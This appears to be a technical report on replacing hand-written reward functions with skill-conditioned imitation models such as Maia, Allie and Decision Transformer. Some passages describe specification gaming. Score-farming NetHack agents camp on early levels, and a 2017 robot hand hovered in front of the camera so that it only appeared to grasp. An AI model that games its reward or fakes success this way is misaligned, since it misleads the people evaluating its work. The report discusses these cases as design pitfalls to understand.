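# Skill-conditioned sequence models as substitutes for hand-written reward functions

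## What does it mean to use a model of skilled behaviour in place of a reward function?

A skill-conditioned sequence model is a machine-learning model that imitates recorded behaviour and takes a level of ability as one of its inputs. Researchers train it on records of people or programs that differ widely in ability, such as the chess games of beginners and masters. They can then set the level and see what a performer at that level would probably do. Because the model estimates how both weak and strong players act, the difference between the two estimates can also be used to grade behaviour. Normally a reward function does this, by giving a number to each action or outcome that a learning agent tries to maximise. A good reward function is hard to write for many tasks, and using the model instead might make writing one unnecessary.

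How much a model of skilled behaviour reduces the need for a reward function depends on where its skill labels come from. Chess ratings, for example, are calculated from wins and losses, and a hand-written reward for chess would also be based on winning. A model conditioned on these ratings therefore still relies on the information a reward would provide, through its labels.

### The basic terms, for a chess player

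Reward functions are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives a number for the result and changes its behaviour to increase the total. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines a *policy* as a mapping from each state to a probability distribution over actions. In a given position, a chess agent's policy might be to move the knight 40% of the time, castle 30% of the time, and so on through the legal moves. The reward function takes a state, an action and the state that follows, and gives a number. In chess, it can give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. The sum of the rewards over one episode, here one game, is the *return*, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

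An agent can also learn chess with no reward at all. In *behavioural cloning*, it learns a policy by predicting the moves of demonstrators, the people whose games make up the training data. This is ordinary supervised learning, with a position as the input and the human's move as the right answer. A *sequence model* suits this task because it predicts the next item from the ones before it. *Allie*, the chess model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), treats a game as a string of moves from a vocabulary of 1,968, much as a language model treats a sentence as a string of words.

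Players of different strength choose different moves in the same position, so a model that only imitates everyone's games cannot make a single prediction that suits them all. Allie therefore also takes the player's rating as an input, as do recent versions of the Maia chess models, including the one in *Chessformer* (2026).

In this report, "skill" always means how good the performer is. The literature also uses the word to mean a particular behaviour. In the robotics paper *DexStitch* (2026), a "skill-conditioned policy" takes the name of a behaviour as its input, so that the robot carries out that behaviour and prepares for the next.

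### Why the hand-written rule goes wrong

Chess is an easy case for a reward function, because everybody agrees on what winning is and games end soon enough for a learner to win some. NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, also has an undisputed goal. The player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface, which players call ascending. A program can easily detect an ascension, but ascensions are so rare that a reward for them alone gives an agent nothing to learn from, as *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the in-game score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends a level.

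*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that ranked entries by number of ascensions (wins) and then by median game score. No entry came near an ascension, so the score decided the ranking. Hambro and colleagues think a higher score generally goes with better play, and 20,000 winning human games averaged 6.98 million points. But the score puts games in the wrong order often enough to matter. A player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with the lowest score they can. The best entry, a hand-coded bot, passed 30,000 points in about one in twenty of its games as a Valkyrie (an easy starting character) without getting anywhere near the amulet.

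Dharna and colleagues add that many high-scoring agents in that competition learned to "camp" on the early levels and kill monsters there repeatedly. The organisers give a milder account, in which they sometimes saw entries deliberately stay on the early levels. This protected weak characters but probably also starved them, since an agent that does not explore runs out of food. The top three places all went to hand-coded bots, so programmers presumably chose some of this behaviour rather than agents discovering it, but the score rewarded it in either case.

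The problem is well known, but people still use the score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) warns that the score does not always correspond to winning and reports a second measure for that reason, but still trains its agents on changes in the score. The second measure comes from *BALROG* (2024), a set of game benchmarks for language models, and is a small step towards the idea behind this line of work. *BALROG* uses records of human games to estimate the probability that a person who reaches a given dungeon level or experience level goes on to win, instead of assigning points by hand.

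A reward is harder to write for driving than for either game, because driving has no agreed result at the end. Knox and colleagues list what a driving reward ought to weigh, including progress, collisions, the law, fuel, the passengers' experience and the effects on people outside the car. The designer must combine all of these into one number. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 published driving papers and judged that 13 rewarded the designer's idea of how a good driver behaves, either as well as or instead of good outcomes. One such rule penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards beyond eight manual sanity checks, which are impractical to apply in so complex a domain.

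### The proposal, and where the reward goes

The alternative to writing a reward function is to train one model on behaviour of mixed quality, including bad examples. Each record has a skill label, which can be anything that marks how good the behaviour was, and the model learns to predict the next action from the situation and the label together. With the label set to a high value, the model predicts what a skilled performer would do. Grading requires the bad examples because a model trained only on masters has no basis for telling a master's move from a move that anyone would make.

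The labelling is the only step in that recipe where someone may have written down a reward. The clearest case is a family of methods called upside-down reinforcement learning. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed to stop predicting rewards and to use them as "task-defining inputs" for supervised learning. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents this way to follow commands such as "obtain so much total reward in so much time". To use the trained agent, one sets the reward input to its maximum, as the textbook-style *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. The method changes how the agent learns, but the designer still needs a working reward function before any episode can be labelled with its return. If that function is NetHack's score, the model will learn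 to imitate high scorers, including campers.

A success flag from an automatic test is also a simple hand-written reward, since somebody wrote the test. A chess rating is less clearly one, because it needs a rule for scoring whole games but chess already supplies that rule. Other labels need no written reward. A driving examiner can sort recordings into good and poor without stating a formula, and a researcher may be able to estimate each demonstrator's expertise from the recordings themselves. These labels rely on somebody's judgement or a statistical assumption instead of a formula. Those can be wrong too, but nobody has to decide in advance how many points a lane change is worth.

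The label often still encodes the reward, and the model mostly adds detail. A chess game gives one result after dozens of moves, and a rating is coarser still because it pools many games. A model that has seen which moves strong players prefer in each position turns this one coarse number into information about single moves that nobody had to write. This could be valuable in NetHack, where a learning agent never ascends, which is how the game is won. A reward for winning is therefore useless to the agent, and the designer falls back on points. Humans do ascend, and there are records of thousands of them doing it. A label could therefore record whether the player won, and the model could learn what winners do differently along the way.

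The skill label applies to the player or to the whole game, so a master's blunder goes into the training data marked as master's play. The model also learns habits that merely accompany strength, such as a fashionable opening, in the same way as habits that cause it.

### What an Elo rating measures

The Elo rating is the label in most of the chess work, and it repays a closer look. It is a number for playing strength, and only differences between ratings carry meaning. In its usual form, a player with rating R who meets an opponent with rating R_opp has the expected score

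E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opp − R) / 400))

where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. With a gap of 200 points in the player's favour the exponent is −0.5, ten to that power is about 0.316, and E comes to 1 / 1.316, or about 0.76. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, uses a printed table in place of the formula and gives the same 0.76 for gaps of 198 to 206 points. An expected score is not quite a chance of winning. A player who wins 60% of the games and draws 32% also averages 0.76.

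After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets how fast ratings change. FIDE uses a K of 20 for most established players below 2400. A player rated 1600 has an expected score of 0.24 against one rated 1800, so a win raises their rating by 20 × 0.76, or about 15 points, and a loss lowers it by about 5.

This calculation does not use the moves played, so two players who win the same games by entirely different means get the same rating. That makes the label easy to collect, but it also means the label alone cannot grade a move. Ratings are also comparable only within the pool of players that produced them. A player rated 1800 on a website and one rated 1800 by a national federation may differ considerably in skill, so a researcher who mixes the two sources may give the model one number for two levels of ability.

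### Two neighbouring ideas

Earlier methods also derive rewards from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* poses the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* addresses tasks like driving, where it is hard to specify how to trade one goal against another. Their method assumes the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features, which the designer still has to choose. The resulting policy does nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward. Both papers infer a reward from good behaviour alone, whereas a skill-conditioned model uses the differences between behaviour at all skill levels. In learning from human preferences, a person repeatedly picks the better of two clips of the agent, and the system infers a reward from those choices.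 Dharna and colleagues describe a well-known failure of this approach from 2017, in which a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the person judging to be grasping it. Skill labels are less exposed to this problem because people assign them to the demonstrators before the agent exists, but the agent can still exploit errors in the model trained on those labels.

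### Acting, judging and training

Using such a model "as a reward" can mean any of three things, each with very different requirements for the model.

When the model is the *acting policy*, the user sets the skill input high and plays the moves the model produces, so no score is needed. The model has to get the likely actions right in the situations its own play leads to, and those can drift away from anything in the records. Weaver, Tang and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *BeTAIL* with a sequence model they had trained on expert human play in the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. They warn that even minor differences between the training data and the track can lead to large deviations in performance.

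As a *judge of actions*, the model grades a move that somebody else made, for instance by comparing the move's probability at high skill with its probability at low skill. Likely moves are easier to grade than rare ones. If hardly any player makes the move at any level, the grade compares two tiny probabilities, each of which the model may have estimated badly. The skill labels must also make a real difference to the predictions, because a model whose predictions barely changed with the label would be useless as a judge, even though it might play respectable chess.

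Using the score as the *training signal for another agent* demands the most of it. A judge only evaluates the moves that come up, but a learning agent keeps changing its policy to raise the score and will sooner or later try actions that no demonstrator took. If the score is too high for any behaviour the agent can reach, training tends to steer the agent towards that behaviour.

Work on adversarial imitation, which is related to the methods here, gives an idea of the gap between using a model to judge behaviour and using it to train a policy. Adversarial imitation relies on a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell an expert's behaviour from a learner's. Weaver and colleagues had no reward from the game, so they froze their sequence model and trained a small corrective policy on top of it, with a discriminator's output as the reward. The summed outputs of the sequence model and the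 corrective policy determined the actions, and the discriminator was a third, separate network. Skill level played no part, since all the demonstrations came from experts. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning Models via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2022) used one discriminator for both judging and training, on the task of summarising news articles. They used it to analyse which of an expert model's word choices earned the most reward, and they trained a novice model of the same design on its output alone. On ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, the expert scored 42.80 and the novice 14.21. Xie and colleagues were studying interpretability and did not investigate the shortfall, which may be due as much to the difficulty of adversarial training as to the quality of the discriminator's output.

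## How is a model trained to play at a chosen skill level?

Researchers can train a chess model to play at a chosen level using ordinary supervised learning on game records and the players' ratings. The published models differ mostly in how they take in the rating, which affects how well their predictions for different levels can be compared.

### From a game record to a loss

Most of the records come from Lichess, a free chess website that publishes its users' games. Each record contains the moves, the result and both players' ratings, which Lichess calculates with Glicko-2, a rating system derived from Elo. Each position in a game becomes one training example for behavioural cloning. The inputs are the position, the two ratings and often some of the preceding moves.

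The model outputs a probability for each possible move. Its loss on the example is the *cross-entropy*, which here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the move played. If the human moved the knight, the loss is 0.92 if the model gave that move a probability of 0.4, and 2.30 if it gave it 0.1. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over millions of such positions.

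Suppose 1,000 players rated 1500 have reached the same position and 400 of them moved the knight. The average loss over those games is lowest when the model gives the knight move a probability of 0.4 and gives a blunder that 50 of them made a probability of 0.05. The loss therefore pushes the model towards the true frequencies of both good and bad moves, and a comparison of strong and weak players depends on those frequencies.

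Recent models also have a second output, which predicts the result of the game. In Maia-3, the model in *Chessformer*, this output gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and its error counts a tenth as much in training as the error on the move. Allie predicts a single number between −1 (Black wins) and 1 (White wins), and a third output predicts how long a human would think before moving. Allie learned to predict results from human games alone, without evaluations from a chess engine. Its predictions still matched the outcomes of games about as well as those of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, although Allie, unlike Stockfish, was given the players' ratings.

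The last step is resampling. The mean rating on Lichess was 1525 in 2020, with only 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. Without resampling, a model would therefore learn mostly how mid-rated players play. Maia-3's developers divide the ratings into 22 bins, with 20 bins of 100 points each between 600 and 2600, one for lower ratings and one for higher ratings. They assign each game to a bin by the average rating of its two players. From every batch of 20,000 games, they keep up to 10 per bin, or at most 220 in total, and discard the rest. This brings the levels close to equal representation in training, but it cannot add variety at levels where few people play. For example, if a batch contains only three games above 2600, the model trains on only those three games from that bin.

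### From nine networks to one

To build the first Maia, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, sorted games into nine bands of 100 rating points, from 1100 to 1900, and trained a separate network on each, rather than giving one network the rating as an input. They used the network design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, but trained it on human games. They also removed the search through future moves that chess programs normally do, so each network picks its move from the position in a single pass.

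An easier approach is to weaken a strong engine by limiting how many moves ahead it looks, as chess websites have long done. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested 15 versions of Stockfish limited in this way. For players of almost every strength, the stronger versions predicted the human's moves better, even though they played far better chess than the human. Partly trained versions of Leela, an open-source copy of AlphaZero, predicted players of all levels about equally well. The Maia networks made the mistakes that weak players make, which neither kind of engine did, and each network was most accurate near the ratings it had been trained on.

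The weakness of this design is that the nine networks are trained separately. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, point out that the networks may predict a sound move at one level, a terrible mistake at the next and a sound move again at the one after. People improve more steadily. This volatility also matters for grading moves, because if the probabilities at high and low skill come from different networks, some of the difference between them results from the separate training rather than from skill.

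Maia-2 is a single network that takes the player's rating as an input. It sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and learns a vector (a list of numbers) called an *embedding* for each one. Tang and colleagues used categories instead of the raw number because behaviour does not change in proportion to rating, and because players within a category tend to share habits and mistakes. However, a 2050 player and a 2600 player both fall into the top category, so Maia-2 represents their skill identically.

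Maia-2 combines the rating with the position through what Tang and colleagues call *skill-aware attention*. It works in three steps:

1. A convolutional network, the kind common in image recognition, turns the board into a stack of feature maps. Each map covers all 64 squares and may respond to some pattern in the position.
2. An attention layer decides how much weight to give each map. It does this by comparing "queries" with "keys", both of which it computes from the maps.
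3. The embeddings of the two players' ratings are added to the queries, so that Q* = Q + (e_a ⊕ e_o)W*. Here e_a belongs to the player about to move, e_o belongs to the opponent, ⊕ joins the two vectors end to end, and W* is a learned matrix.

In Maia-2, the position passes through the same convolutional network at every skill level, and the players' ratings change which of the network's features count. Maia-2 added the opponent's rating as an input, since the 2020 networks learned only from games between players in the same rating band. People may well play more cautiously against someone much stronger. Games between players of very different ratings are rare, so Tang and colleagues over-sampled them.

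The single network, Maia-2, behaved more coherently than the nine separate networks by one measure. In a random sample of positions, the probability of the correct move rose at every step up in skill in 27% of positions for Maia-2 and 1% for the separate networks. The measure is strict, because one small dip anywhere along the scale makes a position fail. But even for Maia-2, in most positions the correct move does not gain probability at every step, so comparing two neighbouring levels is much less reliable than comparing two distant ones.

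### Ratings as points on a line

Allie and Maia-3 dropped the categories. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* first considers the most direct way to give a language model a rating, which is to use one token (vocabulary item) for every value from 500 to 3000. Many of these 2,501 tokens would be attached to very few games. The tokens would also have no built-in order, so the model would have to learn from the games that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2900.

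Allie has two learned vectors instead, one for a weak player and one for a strong player, and mixes them according to the rating k:

e_k = γ·e_weak + (1 − γ)·e_strong

In Allie, the weak vector stands for a rating of 500 and the strong one for 3000, so γ = (3000 − k) / 2500. For a player rated 1500, γ is 1500 / 2500 = 0.6, and the model receives 0.6 of the weak vector plus 0.4 of the strong one. Maia-3 uses the same formula with anchors at 0 and 5000, so γ = (5000 − k) / 5000, which gives 0.7 for the same player. Each model learns its own pair of vectors, and the two values of γ differ only because the scales have different endpoints.

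Interpolation helps with sparse ratings because every game trains both vectors. A game by a 1500 player adjusts Allie's weak vector with a weight of 0.6 and its strong vector with a weight of 0.4. A rating of 2717 may be very rare in the data, but its embedding is a mixture of two vectors trained on millions of other games. Close ratings also get close embeddings, since γ is 0.598 for a 1505 player and 0.6 for a 1500 player.

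Interpolation makes the input change linearly between ratings, but the network that processes it is non-linear and can respond sharply at some ratings and barely at others. The model therefore still avoids the assumption that Tang and colleagues wanted to avoid, that behaviour changes in proportion to rating. *Chessformer* notes that a plain number as input would have the same expressive power, and that its developers kept the vectors for flexibility, for example to represent an individual's style. Whether interpolation predicts moves better than categories remains untested, since Maia-3 differs from Maia-2 in many other ways and its developers did not vary the rating input by itself.

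Maia-3's anchors also lie outside the range of real players' ratings, which runs from roughly 500 to 3000. The formula accepts a rating of 4000, but the data contains no games by players at that level.

The skill level can also be set in words. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) started with a version of Leela that already played strongly and froze its weights. They added a language model that reads a prompt, such as a description of the players' ratings and the opening, and a side branch that adjusts the frozen network's internal signals in response. The adjustments start at zero, so before training the system plays exactly like the original engine. They then trained the system on about 67 million positions, compared with 9.15 billion for Maia-2.

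UniMaia's move probabilities change fairly smoothly as the rating in the prompt rises. But when the prompt gives a rating far below those in the training data, its play gets stronger again. Siu and Istead attribute this to the frozen engine, whose influence dominates where there were few weak games to counteract it. Small changes in the prompt's phrasing or format can also noticeably change UniMaia's moves, a problem that a numerical input avoids.

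### How often the models match a human

The usual measure of such a model is its *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which its most probable move is the one the human played. Most recent papers report it on a test set that Allie's developers assembled, with 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games (games in which each player has only a few minutes in total) of 2022. They left out the opening moves, which players often know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. According to *Chessformer*, the results are:

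| Model | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Allie without search | 55.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Maia (the network closest to the player's rating) | 51.6% |

GPT-3.5 is a general language model from OpenAI that is not known to have been trained specifically for chess. Allie's developers gave it each game in standard notation and had it continue the text. The header in their published prompt names Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2900 and 2800, so it doesn't indicate the real players' level.

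Differences of about one percentage point are weak evidence that one model is better than another. When Siu and Istead ran the older models on Allie's benchmark themselves, they got 56.4% for Allie without search, 52.3% for a version of Maia-2 trained on blitz and 50.4% for Maia. The models ranked in the same order as before, but their scores differed from the earlier figures by up to 1.2 points.

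Some of the progress also comes from showing the model earlier positions, rather than from better handling of skill. Maia-2 receives only the current position, because its developers expected the earlier moves to add very little. When Maia-3's developers tested this on a small version of their model, it reached 54.0% with the current position alone and 55.4% with the previous seven positions as well. The gain was largest for weak players, perhaps because their recent moves contain information about them that the rating does not.

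No model can predict moves with 100% accuracy, because people with the same rating play different moves in the same position. If half of them castle, 30% move the knight and 20% push a pawn, a perfect model predicts castling and is right half the time. Maia-3's developers distinguish this uncertainty, which no model can remove, from uncertainty that a better model could reduce. Weak players are easy to model but erratic, and accuracy on their moves seems to level off at around 50%. Strong players are more consistent, but their moves are harder to work out. Maia-3 improved most on strong players' moves, by up to five percentage points over earlier models that don't use search, and making the model larger also helped most on these moves.

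Move-matching accuracy is not enough by itself for grading behaviour, because it ignores every probability except the largest. A model could identify the most likely move correctly every time and still be badly wrong about how often people blunder. Siu and Istead therefore also report *expected accuracy*, the average probability that a model gives to the move actually played. On Allie's benchmark, the basic UniMaia predicts the human's move 55.5% of the time, compared with 54.7% for a version with extra training on clock times and game outcomes. But the version with extra training has the higher expected accuracy, 43.8% compared with 42.2%, so there is more reason to prefer it as a judge of moves.

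### Rank and era in Go

The method also applies to Go, where players have ranks instead of Elo ratings. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, has an additional network trained on human games. That network takes as input the position, the player's rank, and the era in which the game was played.

The second input, the era, helps keep the model from treating fashionable openings as a sign of strength. Go openings changed a great deal after programs such as AlphaGo began to beat professionals. A user can hold the era fixed and vary only the rank. This works only if the data contains players of different ranks within each era, because otherwise the network can't learn the two effects separately.

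### Does a model set to 1500 play like a 1500?

A model can predict the moves of 2500-rated players well and still lose to them. One reason, as KataGo's developers warn of their human-trained network, is that it has no look-ahead. A strong player often finds a move by working through the replies to it, whereas the network has to find the same move without doing so. It will usually succeed, but if just 2% of a model's moves are serious mistakes that a real expert would have avoided, it has about a 55% chance of making at least one in 40 moves.

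Even with the same network and rating input, playing strength also depends on how the program picks a move from the probabilities. Drawing moves at random in proportion to their probabilities reproduces the human mix of good moves and blunders, while always playing the most probable move removes the rare blunders and usually makes the play stronger.

Allie's developers measured how far actual strength differs from nominal strength. They put several systems on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 blitz games against them. Allie normally set its rating input to the opponent's rating, so a well-calibrated system should have scored about 50% at every level. The developers calculated each system's performance rating against each group of opponents and took its distance from the group's average rating as the error.

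| System | Mean error | Largest error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, closest network | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, moves drawn at random | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, always set to 2500, top move | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

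Without search, Allie played close to its nominal strength against weak players and far below it against strong ones. Set to about 2500 and sampling its moves, it performed at 2136. Always playing its top move raised this to 2260, still 240 points short. The top-move version's errors look large mainly because its setting stayed at 2500 against everyone, including beginners. For use as an acting policy, then, the rating input is roughly accurate at the bottom of the scale but far too high at the top, where accuracy matters most.

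Allie's developers closed the gap with Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program tries out continuations from the current position and favours those that seem to lead to a win. Allie's own move probabilities suggest which continuations to try, and its predicted result says how good the outcome looks. The search then looks for the move probabilities π that maximise

Σ Q(s, a)·π(s, a) − λ·D_KL(π ‖ p)

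Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of move a in position s, p is the model's original prediction of human play, and D_KL measures how far π departs from p. A larger λ keeps play closer to what a human would do and puts less weight on winning.

In the adaptive version, the number of continuations depends on how long the model predicts a human would think. The average is 50, so a position in which people typically take twice as long gets about 100. The fixed version does the same total amount of search but performed 210 points worse against 2500-rated opponents. Both versions matched 55.9% of human moves, compared with 55.7% without search, so the extra strength did not make Allie's play less humanlike. Against the weakest players, however, search made Allie slightly too strong.

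Search makes the game's result an explicit goal again. The move probabilities and predicted results both come from human games, so nobody had to write an evaluation of positions by hand. But the system with search, which reached a rating of 2528, was maximising its chance of winning within limits set by imitation, whereas imitation alone reached 2136.

Reports from individual players are weaker evidence. Several who played Allie complained of blunders late in the game, yet its accuracy at predicting human moves increases as games go on. They also knew they were facing a program, which may have affected what they noticed. The developers' tests also do not cover every model. A model card for Maia-2, Hugging Face's *Maia 2 Blitz*, cautions that the model "is not a calibrated estimate of an individual player's strength". The repository for CSSLab's *Maia-2* now recommends Maia-3 for new projects,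 but the accuracy figures for Maia-3 measure how well it predicts moves, not how strongly it plays at each setting.

### What the skill input changes inside the network

A model that plays like a beginner may have analyzed the position incorrectly, or it may have analyzed it correctly and chosen a beginner's move anyway. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two cases in Maia-2. They collected over a million positions where the model blunders at its lowest rating but plays the best move at some higher rating. They then changed only the rating, keeping the positions and weights fixed.

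Jiao and colleagues first used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact about the position from the network's internal activity. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether an enemy piece threatens the queen. Average accuracy was about 96% and hardly varied with the rating. A probe trained at one rating also worked at the others. The network therefore contains the information about the threat even when the model, playing as a beginner, does not respond to it.

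Jiao and colleagues' second test was whether that information is enough to find the better move. They froze everything except the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into move probabilities, and retrained that layer to choose the best move, separately for each of 71 concepts. In new positions at settings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The starting figure is low because they had selected positions where the model blunders at its lowest setting, but the size of the increase shows how much information about the best move the low-skill state already contains. A final layer trained only on the network's highest-skill states did almost as well when they applied it to the low-skill ones, reaching 80.0%.

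The improvement from retraining was specific to the concept trained. A generally better chess player would also have improved on the other concepts, but a layer trained on one concept did worse on the others, on average, than the original layer at every band of settings above the lowest. Jiao and colleagues also left the weights alone and amplified the internal features most associated with each concept. This raised the share of best moves below 1200 to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features.

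These experiments do not show where in Maia-2 the adjustment happens. The rating enters at the attention layers and the final layer is the same for all ratings, so retraining the final layer shows only that the information can be recovered there. The probes also test only for facts about the current board. A plan several moves deep might be missing at low settings, and the probes would not detect that.

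*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) examines a mid-sized version of Maia-3. The model has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which are small units that move information between squares. Litman removed each head in turn, at 19 rating settings from 700 to 2500, and recorded how much the model's score for a particular move changed. The average layer of the heads, weighted by the size of their effects, indicates how deep in the network the computation for that move takes place.

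He focused on forks, moves in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. As the rating rose, the processing of forks moved to deeper layers at each of the 18 steps, by a total of about 0.5 layers for pawns, bishops and rooks and 0.88 for knights. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating. The contributions of two later heads, which seem to handle the geometry of knight moves, grew four- to eightfold and reached 30% of the total effect on knight forks. A higher rating thus seems to add specialised processing to a basic routine shared by all levels.

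To check whether the shift merely reflected the higher probability the model assigns to good moves as the rating rises, Litman also measured blunders in the same positions. Blunders become less probable at higher ratings, yet the computation for them also moved deeper, by 0.2 to 0.3 layers. A second measure that did not involve removing heads gave similar results. The study needs replication because it has a single author, covers only one model size in detail, and used hand-written rules to select the forks.

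Litman's results and those of Jiao and colleagues are compatible, though they concern different models and measurements. In both, the skill input mostly changes how much the network's later processing influences the move, not whether the model has knowledge of the board. A model set to a low rating may therefore have far more information than its moves show, and its weak play is poor evidence of how well it could play at another setting.

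Litman's figures also suggest that the rating input has more effect at low ratings than at high ones. For knight forks, almost half of the shift happens between 700 and 1000, and only about a tenth between 2000 and 2500. If the predicted moves follow the same pattern, the model will distinguish a beginner from a club player much more clearly than a strong amateur from a master. A judge built on it would then be least sensitive at the level where users most want to tell good behaviour from very good behaviour.

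## What can replace a rating where none exists?

Chess players have ratings because they play one another often and a website records who won. People who demonstrate tasks for robots, such as stacking bowls, have no such ratings, and recordings of their work usually come with no measure of each person's skill. Researchers who want a skill label therefore have to make one. They have used the total reward an episode earned, whether it succeeded, whether each step went better than expected, and each demonstrator's ability as estimated from the demonstrations alone. Estimating ability avoids the complete reward function needed to compute total reward, but it depends much more on assumptions about how good and bad demonstrators behave.

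### The return of an episode

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, took an idea close to upside-down reinforcement learning and applied it to a transformer, the network design behind large language models. They write each episode as one long sequence:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here, s is a state, a is an action, and R̂ is the *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. If an episode earns 3 points at the first step and 87 afterwards, R̂₁ is 90 and R̂₂ is 87. The return comes before the action because the model predicts each item only from earlier ones. The return leaves out past rewards because the user wants to ask for a future result.

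The model trains on stretches of K steps, or 3K tokens, and learns to predict each action from everything up to and including the current state. The loss is cross-entropy if the actions are discrete, like chess moves, and mean squared error if they are continuous, like the forces at a robot's joints. Chen and colleagues found no need for the model to predict the states or returns as well.

The user gives the model a target return and the starting state. The model produces an action, the program subtracts the reward earned from the target, and the model receives the new target and the new state. An agent that aims for 90 and earns 3 next aims for 87. Chen and colleagues describe setting the target as choosing the policy's expertise, so the target serves the same purpose as the rating input in Maia or Allie. But the procedure needs the reward function both to label the training data and to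 update the target at every step while the agent acts. A chess model with a rating input needs no reward during a game.

Chen and colleagues tested the Decision Transformer on recorded behaviour of other programs. For four Atari games, they used 500,000 recorded steps, 1% of a larger dataset, and scaled the scores so that 0 is random play and 100 is a professional gamer. On Breakout, the Decision Transformer scored 268 and the same network without the return input scored 139. On Qbert, they scored 15 and 17. The results were more consistent on nine datasets of simulated robots learning to walk, hop or run, where the average was 74.7 with the return input and 46.4 without it. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a standard reinforcement-learning method for fixed datasets, averaged 63.9.

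A simpler way to use the returns is to discard the bad episodes and clone the rest. Chen and colleagues found that on eight of the robot datasets, cloning only the best 10% of the data scored 56.7, about the same as the Decision Transformer's 56.1. On Breakout, where data was scarce, the same filter left too little to learn from, and the score fell to 28.5. So for a policy that acts and has plenty of data, return labels may do little more than filtering would. A model that grades actions cannot use the filter, because it needs the bad examples too.

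The transformer may matter less than the return input. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) reports a finding by Emmons and colleagues, who named this family of methods RvS (reinforcement learning via supervised learning). On most tasks, a plain two-layer network with enough regularisation (measures against overfitting) could do better than a transformer while using a fraction of the computation. Paster and colleagues got similar results from a plain network in their own tests. Chen and colleagues found a plain network worse than a transformer on Atari, but they compared versions without the return input. These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from training on actions together with their outcomes, which almost any network can do.

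### A success flag

Some tasks have a result that anyone can check, such as whether the nut is on the rod or the program passes its tests. A success flag records only whether the result was achieved, and is itself a very simple hand-written reward. Developers of language models use the same kind of label when they fine-tune a model on its own answers that passed a check.

The effect of conditioning on success follows from Bayes' rule, as Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the demonstrators take action a in state s. Let Q(s, a) be the chance that the episode succeeds after that action, and V(s) the chance of success from s averaged over all the actions they take. Then

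p(a | s, success) = p(a | s) · p(success | s, a) / p(success | s) = π(a|s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

Conditioning on success multiplies each action's probability by its success rate divided by the average success rate. Suppose demonstrators choose equally often between two actions that succeed 80% and 40% of the time, for an average of 60%. Given success, the better action has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6, or two thirds, and the worse one has a probability of one third. A policy with those probabilities succeeds 66.7% of the time.

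For a task with a single step, the gain has a simple form. The new success rate is the sum of π(a|s) · Q(s, a)² / V(s) over the actions. Subtracting the old rate V gives

gain = (E[Q²] − V²) / V = Var(Q) / V

where the mean and variance are over the actions the demonstrators take. In the example, each success rate lies 0.2 from the average, so the variance is 0.04 and the gain is 0.04 / 0.6, or 6.7 percentage points. The better action was available to the model all along, and a policy that always took it would succeed 80% of the time. Conditioning moves only part of the way. If the new policy generates fresh data and the researcher conditions on success again, the rate rises to 72%, then to 75.6%, and so on towards 80%.

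The formula also lets us use success flags to grade actions. If one model learns both how likely people are to take an action in general and how likely they are to take it when they succeed, we can divide the second probability by the first. This gives Q/V, the action's success rate relative to the average, without estimating Q directly.

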